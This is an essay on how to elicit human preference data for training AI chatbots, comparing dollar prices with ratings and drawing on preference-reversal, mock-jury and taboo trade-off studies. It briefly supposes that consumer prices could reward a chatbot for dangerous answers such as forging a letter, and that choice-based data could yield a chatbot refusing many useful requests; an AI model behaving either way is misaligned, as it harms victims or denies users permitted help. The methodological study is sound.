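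Researchers still disagree about what causes some reversals. In *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, Li and Loomes (2022) found about as many reversals as earlier researchers had when people considered payments at different future dates. But many of the choices were also inconsistent with one another, which a bias in pricing alone would not explain.

### Pricing one improvement at a time

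People usually price things separately but choose between them side by side. Hsee and colleagues show that this difference can reverse a ranking even when every answer is in dollars. They asked students to price two CD players, one that held more discs and one with cleaner sound, which they described with an unfamiliar distortion figure. Students who saw both players offered $228 for the one with cleaner sound and $204 for the one that held more discs. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the one with cleaner sound and $256 for the one that held more discs. The reversal disappeared when the researchers told students the range of distortion figures on the market, which let the students tell a good figure from a bad one.

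The cause matters for CardinalPrefs, whose raters priced one improvement at a time. If separate pricing causes a distortion, a developer can keep using dollars and show raters several improvements together, but if compatibility causes it, the developer needs a different unit. Separate pricing is probably not the whole explanation, because the Denver households that named prices saw all three upgrades in the same questionnaire and still favored the consumer goods.

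### A prediction for AI answers

For AI answers, this argument is a prediction, not a finding. People pay for cookbooks, oven thermometers and copy-editing, but nobody pays for a chatbot to refuse to forge a bank letter. Asking people to value improvements in dollars should therefore favour a corrected oven temperature or clearer prose, while asking them to compare the improvements directly should favour the refusal.

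The prediction is about how one improvement ranks against another. Within the letter pair, a CardinalPrefs rater decides that the refusal is better before pricing it, so the risk is too low a price. Suppose clearer prose scores 5 for private use and 0 for moral importance, while the refusal scores 0 and 10. At equal weights, the refusal is worth twice as much as the prose. If the dollar question raises the weight on private use from 0.5 to 0.6, the refusal is worth only a third more. Above two thirds, the prose is worth more. A very serious harm may therefore keep its rank within a pair and still count for too little in training.

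Practice alone may not make raters more consistent. Slovic describes how economists tried to use real payoffs and clearer instructions to eliminate reversals between bets, and mostly failed. They succeeded in markets that combined repetition with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters get plenty of repetition, but they don't normally lose money when two of their prices conflict.

### What people want and what they endorse

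The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes between what people want for themselves, as consumers, and what they think, as citizens, their community ought to do. Someone can drive to work every day and vote for a tax on driving without contradicting themselves. On this view, the air quality reversal need not be a mistake, because the pricing question may lead people to answer as consumers and the comparison may lead them to answer as citizens.

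Hsee and colleagues similarly suggest that choosing a small upgrade for yourself over cleaner air for a whole city may feel selfish, whereas a person who prices the air alone may consider only their own benefit. But the Denver survey gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Its comparison questions included an instruction not to consider the value of cleaner air to other people, while its pricing questions did not. This should have made cleaner air less appealing in the comparisons, yet households favored it more there than when pricing. Some households may have ignored the instruction.

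Whatever causes the reversal, the price a consumer would pay can leave out harm to other people. Suppose the user would pay $50 for the forged letter, and his grandmother would lose $5,000. An economist who counted both amounts would value the forgery at minus $4,950. But only the user is a customer, so his bid for a chatbot that writes such letters would show a gain of $50. Subscription bids like those in *PRISM-X* could therefore reward a chatbot for giving dangerous answers.

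A rater gains nothing from either the letter or the refusal, so one answering strictly as a consumer should offer $0. That answer would be honest, but as a measure of the harm it would be wrong by thousands of dollars.

### Can a better survey solve the problem?

Economists call this kind of survey contingent valuation, and many who use it think careful design can solve much of the problem. In a good survey, respondents learn exactly what the money would buy and who else would pay. In a referendum format, they say how they would vote on a measure that would raise everyone's costs, which encourages them to answer as citizens and makes it harder to object that somebody else should pay. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) criticise current methods in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, but acknowledge that survey values have agreed to within about 50% with estimates from actual behaviour,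 such as travel spending.

In Denver, Schulze and colleagues asked households to imagine a referendum on a fuel tax for cleaner air and give the highest cost at which they would still vote yes. The amounts did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary version. About 61% of households gave a usable answer, compared with 65% in the ordinary version, so the referendum format did not reduce refusals. The test was limited because people still had to name an amount instead of voting on a fixed one. They also didn't price a camera or a television, so we can't tell from this test whether a referendum prevents reversals.

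A proper referendum would also be expensive. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, note that the recommended procedure at the time devoted a whole face-to-face interview to one yes-or-no answer. No developer could do that for every pair of answers. More realistically, a developer could hold votes on a few general rules, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to forge bank letters if refusing added $1 a month to every subscription. The result would help set a policy but wouldn't price individual answers.

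Prices may still be steadier than choices, as the consumer experiments in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* found. But a method that always favours familiar goods would also give steady results.

### Which ranking should count?

*Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* describes several ways to check a stated price. Researchers can compare it with what people actually pay, or with an estimate based on their behaviour. They can also check whether it changes as theory predicts, such as by rising when people would get more of the good.

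Researchers could check the oven price by selling corrections to cooks. For the letter, real payments would be a poor standard because, like stated prices, they would leave out the grandmother's loss. A better check would be whether the price rises with the number of victims and the money they lose. The price may fail this check. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, warns that people often judge value by a general sense of importance that ignores quantity, and that a good's cost can influence them as well as its benefit.

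Direct choice isn't always correct either. If prominence leads people to favour the safer answer no matter how little harm it prevents, a developer who relies on their choices could build a chatbot that refuses many useful requests. Slovic thinks people often have no fixed ranking for either method to uncover, and construct one when asked.

The right ranking therefore depends on what the developer wants to decide. Consumer prices are suitable for setting a subscription fee. A private price, even a perfectly consistent one, is the wrong measure for decisions about harmful answers, which require judgments that include the people who would be harmed. Gregory and colleagues propose breaking a complicated value into its parts and helping people weigh them explicitly. A developer could similarly have raters judge usefulness and harm separately, then decide openly how much usefulness to give up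 to avoid a given harm.

Raters may be able to judge how serious a harm is without a dollar figure in mind. Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard financial loss, saying how many times worse or better each death was for society. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The average multiples should have differed by a factor of 100, but they were almost the same. For a death caused by alcohol, they were 0.91 and 0.89. The two groups also ranked the causes in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94.

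This is a warning about the CardinalPrefs ratings that value improvements as multiples of a reference improvement. The multiples may rank flaws reliably, but if a developer converts them into dollars, the result could depend mostly on the choice of reference.

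## Mock juries: shared outrage and scattered dollar awards

When people judged deaths as multiples of a standard financial loss, their multiples hardly changed even though the loss changed a hundredfold. Similarly, people in mock jury experiments largely agree on how badly a company has behaved but differ enormously on how much it should pay. These experiments concern lawsuits rather than AI answers, but they are useful here because the researchers asked people to judge the same wrongdoing in both ratings and dollars.

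### Three questions about the same cases

In many American lawsuits, a jury can award punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's compensation that is meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein studied how people choose that sum in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). They describe the experiment in more detail in a companion paper, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997).

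The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid each of them $35. Everyone read ten short accounts of a customer suing a company over an injury. The ten cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the severity of the injury. They told everyone to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages in dollars, with no upper limit.

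The researchers simulated juries to see how well small groups would agree with each other. For each version of each case, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They repeated this with fresh draws and correlated the two sets of 28 verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the second set of juries perfectly reproduced the pattern of the first.

| Question | Agreement between 12-person juries | Agreement between 30-person juries |
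|---|---|---|
| How outrageous was it? | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| How severe should the punishment be? | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| How many dollars should the company pay? | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case that drew the harshest punishment ratings, 95% of the simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. Yet average punishment ratings correlated at 0.96 or higher between men and women, between ethnic groups, and between richer and poorer people. Twelve people's punishment ratings even predicted the whole sample's typical dollar award better (0.77) than twelve people's dollar awards did (0.69).

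Real juries hear both sides and discuss the case. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a follow-up in which about 3,000 people deliberated in small groups. Discussion raised the dollar awards, and in 27% of cases the group's award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had named beforehand. The median of individual answers was therefore a poor estimate of a real verdict. Discussion didn't eliminate the scatter, though. *Punitive Damages*, a later book about experiments with more than 600 mock juries, reports the same mix of moral agreement and erratic awards. A developer who asked raters to agree on a price together might get higher prices rather than more consistent ones.

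Exxon funded the original experiment and had an obvious interest in limiting such awards. The researchers say the company is not responsible for their analysis.

### A scale with no reference amount

The researchers' explanation comes from laboratory work on the senses. A category scale, like the 0-to-6 scale for outrage, has a top and a bottom, both labeled with words. A magnitude scale starts at a meaningful zero and has no upper end. When psychologists ask people to judge the brightness of lights on a magnitude scale, they usually supply a modulus, which is a reference light with a fixed number. Without one, people choose their own. One person might call a light 200 and another might call the same light 10. They might then call a brighter light 500 and 25. Both are saying that the second light is two and a half times as bright as the first.

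Dollars work the same way for jurors, who have no case with a known correct award to start from. According to Sunstein, groups that rate a company's conduct a 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. He adds in *Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) that such scatter can arise even when people have no meaningful disagreement.

Two results support the explanation. People whose awards were higher on average also varied their awards more (a correlation of 0.90), as one would expect if each person multiplied a shared judgment by a personal number. People also agreed much more about the awards than the raw dollar amounts showed. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, report that differences between cases explained 49% of the variation in punishment ratings but only 6% of the variation in awards. The 6% rose to 42% when they took the logarithm of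 each award, and to 51% when they instead replaced each person's awards with ranks.

The experiment doesn't show that asking for dollar amounts distorts moral judgments more than others, because nobody in it judged an everyday mistake such as a wrong oven temperature. *PRISM-X* suggests that the problem extends beyond moral judgments, since differences between people accounted for far more of the variation in bids than in ratings, even for ordinary conversations. Raters pricing small improvements also have everyday purchases to guide them, unlike jurors punishing a company.

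Dollars could still add more noise to ethical judgments if people put higher prices on them. On magnitude scales, the spread of people's answers grows roughly in proportion to their average. Suppose prices for the correct oven temperature average $1 and typically differ from that average by $1. If prices for refusing to forge the letter average $50, they will typically differ from it by $50. Under the squared-error rule used with CardinalPrefs, the errors on the letter pair then count 2,500 times as much. A quality flaw that people priced at $50 would be just as noisy, so a fair test should compare flaws of similar seriousness.

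Dollar awards vary less when people have a modulus, or reference point. Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less after people saw average awards or examples from similar cases. The CardinalPrefs raters who valued everything against a reference improvement also had a modulus.

But a reference amount can also pull answers towards it, so raters given the same one can agree on a figure that is wrong. In another experiment, visitors to a San Francisco museum considered whether they would pay a particular sum to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then named the most they would pay. The average was $20.30 when the first sum was $5 and $143.12 when it was $400.

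### Dollars as a way of expressing an attitude

Kahneman and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than the scale. On public issues, they argue, people often have no price in mind for a survey to find. They have an attitude, a feeling for or against something that varies in strength, and when a researcher asks for dollars they express it in dollars. The researchers write any such answer X as

X = A + S + e

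where A is the underlying feeling, S is whatever is specific to the question and e is error. In the mock-jury experiment, the size of the company belonged to S. It had no significant effect on ratings of outrage or punishment, but awards averaged about $1.0 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones.

If A dominates, different questions should rank issues in much the same order. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with 37 public problems and 1,441 museum visitors, who either stated their WTP for a solution or rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Average WTP ranked the problems much as the ratings did, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. A developer who only wants to rank flaws would then learn much the same from average dollar answers as from ratings, but would need more raters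 to get equally reliable results.

Attitudes also depend on what people compare a thing with. Kahneman and colleagues asked 114 people to set punitive damages for a company whose faulty safety cap had led to a child's serious injury, for a company that had committed business fraud, or for both. People who saw one case awarded a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who saw both, 75% punished the injury more heavily, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. The fraud seems to have looked bad compared with other financial offences but much less serious compared with a child's injury.

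Raters who price one pair of answers at a time might likewise compare the forged letter only with other frauds and the oven mistake only with other cooking mistakes. Switching from dollars to points might not help, because the researchers later found similar reversals in ratings of outrage.

The argument is limited because its evidence comes from hypothetical questions about public issues, and Kahneman and colleagues accept that ordinary economic theory may still describe decisions with real consequences. A cook could therefore be naming a real price for a correct recipe but expressing disapproval with a figure for the forged letter. Adding the two figures would then make little sense, although nobody has tested this with raters.

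### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People should normally be willing to pay more to do more good. In a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and respond to that picture, which doesn't change with the number of birds. A rater could likewise picture one grandmother and offer as much money to stop a letter meant for her as to stop a template meant for 10,000 people. This would matter most for ethical flaws if the number of people they harm varies more than the number affected by a clumsy sentence.

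Money doesn't seem to cause the insensitivity to quantity. Baron notes that ratings of importance show it too, and that it also occurs with private goods. People would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. But the insensitivity is more harmful when answers are in dollars, because a developer will be tempted to add them up.

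Defenders of valuation surveys reply that a weak response to quantity can be reasonable, since a household has a limited budget and may care less about cleaning a second lake after paying to clean the first. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell blame badly designed surveys. They describe a study of chlorinated drinking water in which people did respond to quantity, offering $3.78 to remove a small risk and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large. Michael Hanemann adds that voting on a proposal at a stated cost is a realistic task, and that surveys of this kind often predict real votes fairly well.

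The critics answer that the sums are too small for household budgets to explain the pattern, and that reminding people of substitutes barely changes their answers. Voting doesn't clearly help either. In a large survey that Baron describes, people valued 57 wilderness areas 57% more highly than one area when they named an amount, but only 34% more when they answered yes or no to a fixed cost. Kahneman and colleagues accept that a survey may predict votes when the real ballot has the same wording and context.

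The defenders have shown that prices can respond to quantity, but a fourfold rise in price for a 600-fold change in quantity is a poor basis for weighing harms against each other. People notice quantities more when they see them side by side, but in experiments on endangered species they still added the size of a population's decline to the value of the species when they should have multiplied the two. It would be safer to have raters judge the harm to one victim and let the developer account for the number of victims separately.

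### Dividing by the standard deviation

Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation. If raters differ only in their modulus, this works. Suppose the true value of an improvement is v and a rater writes m × v, where m is the rater's personal multiplier. The standard deviation of the prices also contains m, so the division cancels it:

(m × v) / (m × SD(v)) = v / SD(v)

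One rater writes $1, $2 and $10, and another writes $100, $200 and $1,000. Dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation gives both raters scores of about 0.20, 0.41 and 2.03.

Suppose two raters price the same five improvements. Four correct quality flaws, and both raters value these at $1, $2, $3 and $4. The fifth is the refusal to forge the letter. The first rater values it at $10 and the second at $1,000,000, which may be the second rater's way of rejecting the question.

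| Treatment of the prices | First rater, $4 quality flaw | First rater, ethical flaw | Second rater, $4 quality flaw | Second rater, ethical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| Divide by the sample standard deviation | 1.13 | 2.83 | 0.000009 | 2.24 |
| Ranks within each rater | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Logarithms (base 10) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| Cap at $100, then divide by the standard deviation | 1.13 | 2.83 | 0.09 | 2.29 |

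After division, the second rater seems to mind the fraud slightly less than the first does, and the second rater's other prices are close to zero. This happens because the million inflates the standard deviation that the developer divides by. When one price is far larger than the others, the standard deviation is close to that price divided by √n, where n is the number of prices. Dividing the huge price by the standard deviation therefore gives about √n, whether the rater wrote a million or a billion.

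With five prices, √n is 2.24, and with 5,000, roughly the average for a CardinalPrefs rater, it is about 71. The same price of one million therefore counts as 2.24 or 71, depending on how many other pairs the rater priced. Such extreme prices were probably rare in Whitfill and Slocum's data, since they report a smooth distribution, but a dataset with more harmful answers might contain more of them.

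Dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation can also remove real differences. The CardinalPrefs raters priced different pairs in the training data, so a rater who happened to receive more dangerous answers would have good reason to give more widely spread prices. The division would erase some of that spread. Assigning pairs to raters at random would reduce this problem.

### Ranks, logarithms and caps

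Ranks completely remove the effect of an extreme price, and they still show that the refusal matters more than the recipe. But they discard the size of every gap. In the example, the two most valuable quality corrections have ranks of 3 and 4, which add up to 7, against 5 for the refusal, although both raters priced the refusal above the two combined. Ranks also depend on which other improvements a rater saw.

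Taking logarithms turns each rater's personal multiplier into an added constant, which a developer can remove by subtracting that rater's average. Logarithms also preserve some of the distance between $10 and $1,000,000. But zero has no logarithm, so the developer must drop any price of zero or first add an arbitrary amount. Adding logarithms is also equivalent to multiplying prices, so the first rater's $3 and $4 corrections together outweigh the $10 refusal (3 × 4 = 12).

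Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that the logarithms of real punitive awards were fairly predictable. Sunstein and colleagues agreed but replied that the parties live in "a world of dollars, not of log dollars". Training has the same difficulty, because Whitfill and Slocum's proof requires values that can be added.

A cap leaves prices below it in ordinary dollars and limits how much one reply can distort the data. Above the cap, a protest, a careless extra zero and a sincere judgment of catastrophe all look the same. If ethical flaws attract the highest prices, a cap mostly limits how much ethics can count. The cap also has to be low to keep the rater's other prices from scoring too little. With a cap of $100, the second rater's $4 flaw still scores only 0.09 after division, compared with 1.13 for the first rater. Dividing by the median works better here because both raters have a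 median of $3, so their $4 flaws both score 1.33. The developer can then decide separately what to do about the million-dollar price.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest avoiding these repairs by collecting ratings and converting them into dollars with a single formula for everyone. In their simulated juries, the converted ratings were closer to the whole sample's median than the juries' own awards were in 25 of 28 cases. In the typical case, the juries' own awards had more than twice the error. The test somewhat favored the formula, because the researchers had fitted it to awards from the same experiment. A developer could do the same with AI answers by asking raters for a score from 0 to 6 and deciding openly how many dollars each point is worth. But because the scale has a maximum, it might not distinguish between the very worst answers.

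## Money offered for sacred values

Anyone who converts ratings of wrongdoing into dollars assumes that every wrong has a price. Many people deny that a child's life, a vote or a friendship has one, and some get angry at the suggestion. Psychologists have studied this reaction in politics, medicine and environmental policy, but not in ratings of AI answers.

### Why a price can offend

People may be unable to put a dollar value on a friendship because the calculation is unfamiliar, but Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, think there is also a moral reason. Someone who seriously works out the price of a friend shows that he isn't much of a friend, so "to compare is to destroy". Difficulty alone wouldn't explain why such comparisons offend people. As Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, people often compare apples with oranges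 at the supermarket, and nobody is ashamed of trading money for groceries.

Fiske and Tetlock distinguish four ways people organise their dealings with each other. In communal sharing, members of a group such as a family share things without keeping count. In authority ranking, people of higher rank give orders or go first. In equality matching, people keep things even, as when each citizen has one vote. In market pricing, they exchange things at a rate. Trade-offs within one arrangement are usually easy. People take offence when someone applies the terms of one arrangement to something that belongs to another, and they usually mind most when market prices enter communal life. For example, it seems monstrous for a parent to bill a child for dinner, but kind for a restaurant owner to feed a hungry stranger for free.

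On this account, a dollar question suits the oven pair, because people already buy recipes, but not the letter pair, because a family's duty to protect a grandmother isn't for sale. This would produce the interaction at issue, in which asking about money damages ethical judgments more than judgments of quality. But cultures differ on what should be for sale, so raters from different countries may object to different questions.

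Another explanation, from Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997), is that people who refuse to trade a value for money are following rules about their own actions, and care about taking part in a deal as well as about its results. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. A rater could similarly refuse any sum to approve the forged letter, even though it is only a dataset entry that no grandmother will receive.

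### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, such as a more accurate recipe and a cheaper subscription. In a taboo trade-off, such as accepting fifty dollars to approve the forged letter, only one side is sacred. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred, as when a chatbot has to choose between a user's privacy and the safety of someone the user has threatened.

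Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about 14 transactions. Five were routine, such as buying a house or paying a cleaner. The other nine were taboo, and included the sale of votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers measured moral outrage by combining the students' anger, their harsh opinions of anyone who would allow the deal and their wish to punish such people. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones.

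Politics made a large difference to how people reacted. The 12 libertarians were hardly bothered by the taboo deals, while the 14 socialists disliked even some routine ones. Liberals objected more than conservatives did to paying doctors and lawyers. Raters with different politics can therefore disagree about whether a question about money is taboo.

The students also rated how keen they were to join a campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights. Among liberals, those who had already read the list of taboo deals averaged 5.68 out of 7, against 4.35 for those who answered before reading it. Among conservatives, the figures were 5.46 and 4.48. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which merely thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values. They accept that the list may instead have made the threat seem more real. Either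 way, a rater who has just priced a forged letter might judge the next few answers more strictly than usual, so one dollar question would also affect the ratings of other pairs.

Making a choice feels different from watching someone else make it. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) gave 84 students in Zurich one routine, one taboo and one tragic decision. In one taboo scenario, the president of a flood-damaged village had to choose between better flood protection and improving the look of the village square. Students found taboo decisions the easiest, rating their difficulty at 2.34 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.89 for routine decisions and 5.25 for tragic ones. But they found taboo decisions slightly more unpleasant than routine ones (3.28 against 2.90).

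The students probably found the taboo decisions easy because they could choose the sacred value without working out how much more it was worth. A rater who only has to pick the refusal over the forged letter can also skip that step, but one who is asked for a price has to work out the difference.

### The hospital administrator

In their second experiment, Tetlock and colleagues tested whether people condemn someone for thinking about a taboo trade-off even when that person makes the right choice. The main character, Robert, managed a hospital's resources and had to decide the fate of Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant.

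In the taboo version, saving Johnny would cost the hospital $1,000,000, which it could otherwise spend on needs such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, the hospital had only one liver, and an equally ill six-year-old boy also needed it. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. He then either saved Johnny or did not. Each of the 228 participants read one of the eight resulting versions.

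Participants rated Robert's decision on scales such as moral to immoral and fair to unfair. The researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

| Choice Robert faced | What he decided | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1,000,000 | Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or $1,000,000 | Kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
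| Johnny or another boy | Saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants gave Robert much less credit for saving Johnny if he had hesitated when money was at stake, but they thought better of him for hesitating when two boys needed the same liver. This reversal was large. Judging by the reported F statistic of 53.81, it accounted for about 20% of the variation in outrage that the other differences between the stories left unexplained. Participants who read that Robert had agonised over the money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who read that he had decided quickly (5.33 against 4.46).

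The taboo depends partly on how the story describes the money. Better equipment and talented doctors would presumably save other patients, so Robert may have faced a tragic trade-off that participants didn't recognize as one. Also, a man who hesitated before turning down the money might take it next time, and participants could reasonably think less of him for that reason alone.

Participants judged Robert rather than naming a price themselves, so the experiment can't show how asking for a dollar amount changes people's answers. It does suggest that raters who share these norms may be reluctant to think carefully about the price of a harm. If so, a developer who wants well-considered prices would get hasty ones, mainly for the most serious ethical flaws.

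### Peace deals with and without added benefits

Robert and Johnny were fictional, and the participants had nothing at stake. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza about a dispute that affected their own lives. The deals in the survey were hypothetical but resembled proposals that politicians in the region often discuss.

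All the participants opposed compromise on the issue in their deal. The researchers classified those who also rejected any trade-off over it, however great the benefit to their people, as moral absolutists. This group included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

Within each survey, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a deal. Some settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in exchange for peace. Others read the same deal, except that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. For the rest, instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. In one of the student experiments, the deal would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years if Palestinians gave up sovereignty over East Jerusalem.

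Adding a benefit to a deal reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, but it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition among absolutists. This pattern appeared in both experiments with settlers and both with students. On one-tailed tests, all p-values were at or below 0.0065 for violence and 0.0025 for outrage. Absolutist refugees responded in the same way. Ginges and colleagues show the increases in graphs but don't give a number for their size.

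Absolutist participants, who wouldn't give up a sacred value for a payment, became less hostile when the other side also gave up something sacred. This symbolic concession reduced the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust by about half (a factor of 0.518), and reduced the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter. It did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

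Later studies have found that offering money backfires elsewhere too. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes one in which 75 Iranians considered a deal to end their country's nuclear programme. Adding $40 billion to the deal reduced support and increased anger among those who thought Iran should never give up the programme, whatever the cost. Few people could have held that view for long, since the programme was relatively new and had no religious history. A rater could likewise come to see a recent rule about AI as sacred.

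In the Israeli and Palestinian experiments, the backfire seems to come from any material reward for giving up a sacred value, not from money in particular. In two of the six, the added benefit was a life free from war or violence, and absolutists responded the same way. A dollar scale that offers no reward might not have this effect.

The experiments also randomly assigned only the deals. Absolutists may have differed from other participants in many ways, such as how much they distrusted the other side. The experiments therefore show who reacted badly to the added benefit, but can't prove that holding the issue sacred was the reason.

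### How firmly people hold these values

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who claim a value is absolute often accept a taboo trade-off once someone rewords it as a routine or tragic one. Scientific American gives two examples of such rewording, speaking of "costs and benefits" instead of money and sacred values, and presenting the trade-off as unavoidable. In the second case, people are more willing to sell their organs for transplant when they hear that it is the only way to save lives.

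Baron and Leshner tested protected values more directly in seven small experiments. In one, 63 people said whether actions such as wiping out a species of fish could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The researchers then asked some of them to imagine a benefit that would justify the action. The share of answers that treated the value as protected fell from 48% to 34% for the actions they had to think about, and stayed about the same (46% and 47%) for the other actions.

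People also refused less often when the harm was small or unlikely. In another experiment, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some consumers or drive wild species to extinction. Some said they would accept the wheat only if it caused no harm, and others said they would reject it even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10,000,000, people who had given these answers approved the wheat in 43% of cases. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5%.

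An infinitely bad outcome should rule out even a tiny risk, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. People may have treated a 1 in 10,000,000 chance as zero. But in a further experiment, participants also became more willing to accept a harm when it would happen fewer times. This suggests that their values weren't infinite, and it fits Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

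Their participants gave 33 examples of exceptions to values they had treated as protected. Of these, 20 traded like for like, such as one species for another, which makes them tragic trade-offs rather than taboo ones. In a separate experiment, participants said that saving a human life could justify an objectionable act in 30% of cases, but that economic benefits could do so in only 11%. People seem more willing to compromise protected values for other serious values than for money.

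Rewording the question also has limits. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, asked people to choose between acting and doing nothing in environmental scenarios, and described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. The wording strongly affected people with few protected values but had no effect on those with strong ones. The people most likely to object to a question about money may therefore be the hardest to persuade by rewording it.

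It is also unclear whether raters are more like the students in these experiments or the settlers. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast random surveys of the parties to a real conflict with the usual practice of recruiting American college students. A rater judging a stranger's forged letter has little personal stake, so raters probably respond more like the students to most harmful answers. They might respond more like the settlers if an answer insulted their religion or concerned a war in their own country.

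### From an offer to a rating question

CardinalPrefs raters put a monetary value on the better answer and are not offered money to accept the worse one, so any amount they name is in favor of the answer they judge morally better. People pay to protect things they hold sacred when they buy a smoke alarm for a child's bedroom or give to charity, and they rarely feel corrupted by it.

A question about willingness to pay still contains a trade-off. If a rater would pay at most $20 to prevent the forged letter, that implies the chatbot may write it if prevention costs $21. By Fiske and Tetlock's definition, even an explicit mental comparison can be taboo, without any offer or sale. They say people find it offensive merely to be asked what their children are worth. A dollar question counts as taboo when the rater thinks no benefit could justify the harm and the wording makes the rater set a sum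 at which the harm may go ahead. This is explicit in a question about willingness to accept but only implied in one about willingness to pay, where some raters won't notice it.

Baron and Spranca's theory also suggests that asking raters what they would pay is safer than asking what they would accept. Baron and Leshner say that protected values tend to apply more to harmful acts than to failures to prevent harm. A rater with such values may therefore object more to approving a forgery for money than to offering too little to stop one. However, Tanner and Medin found that protected values were more often linked to a duty to act than to a ban on acting. A rater who feels such a duty might feel obliged to offer all their money to stop the forgery.

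People who hold a value sacred can sometimes name a price for protecting it. Baron and Leshner describe an earlier experiment in which Baron and Spranca asked people how much they would pay to save endangered species at different chances of success. Those with protected values adjusted their offers as the chances changed, but by less than others did. If the same is true of AI answers, such raters may give usable prices that differ too little between a probable fraud and an unlikely one.

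Experiments with ordinary purchases suggest that these prices might also be too high. In *The price of not putting a price on love* (McGraw, Davis and colleagues, 2016), 21 students adjusted pairs of engagement rings until they found both rings in each pair equally attractive. They then chose between the two, which should have produced about an even split. When one ring was better and more expensive, the students chose it 89% of the time. When the rings differed only in colour and size, the split was close to even. McGraw and colleagues conclude that people avoid weighing money against love by paying more. The sample was small and the students were thinking about their own relationships, so raters may be less generous when the question is about somebody else's family.

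Baron and Leshner propose getting prices from people who refuse to make trade-offs by asking about a small risk and scaling up the answer. If a rater would pay 5 cents to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful fraud, the implied value of preventing the fraud is $50. But if the same rater also offered 5 cents to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance, the implied value would be $500. The method works only if prices are proportional to the risk, and people with protected values seem especially unlikely to adjust their prices that much.

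A developer could avoid the taboo by asking raters to compare one harm with another, such as the forged letter with a leak of the grandmother's medical records. Asking what the developer should spend might also produce more answers, because it sounds like a routine budget decision. But some raters might answer only because the wording hid what they would have objected to.

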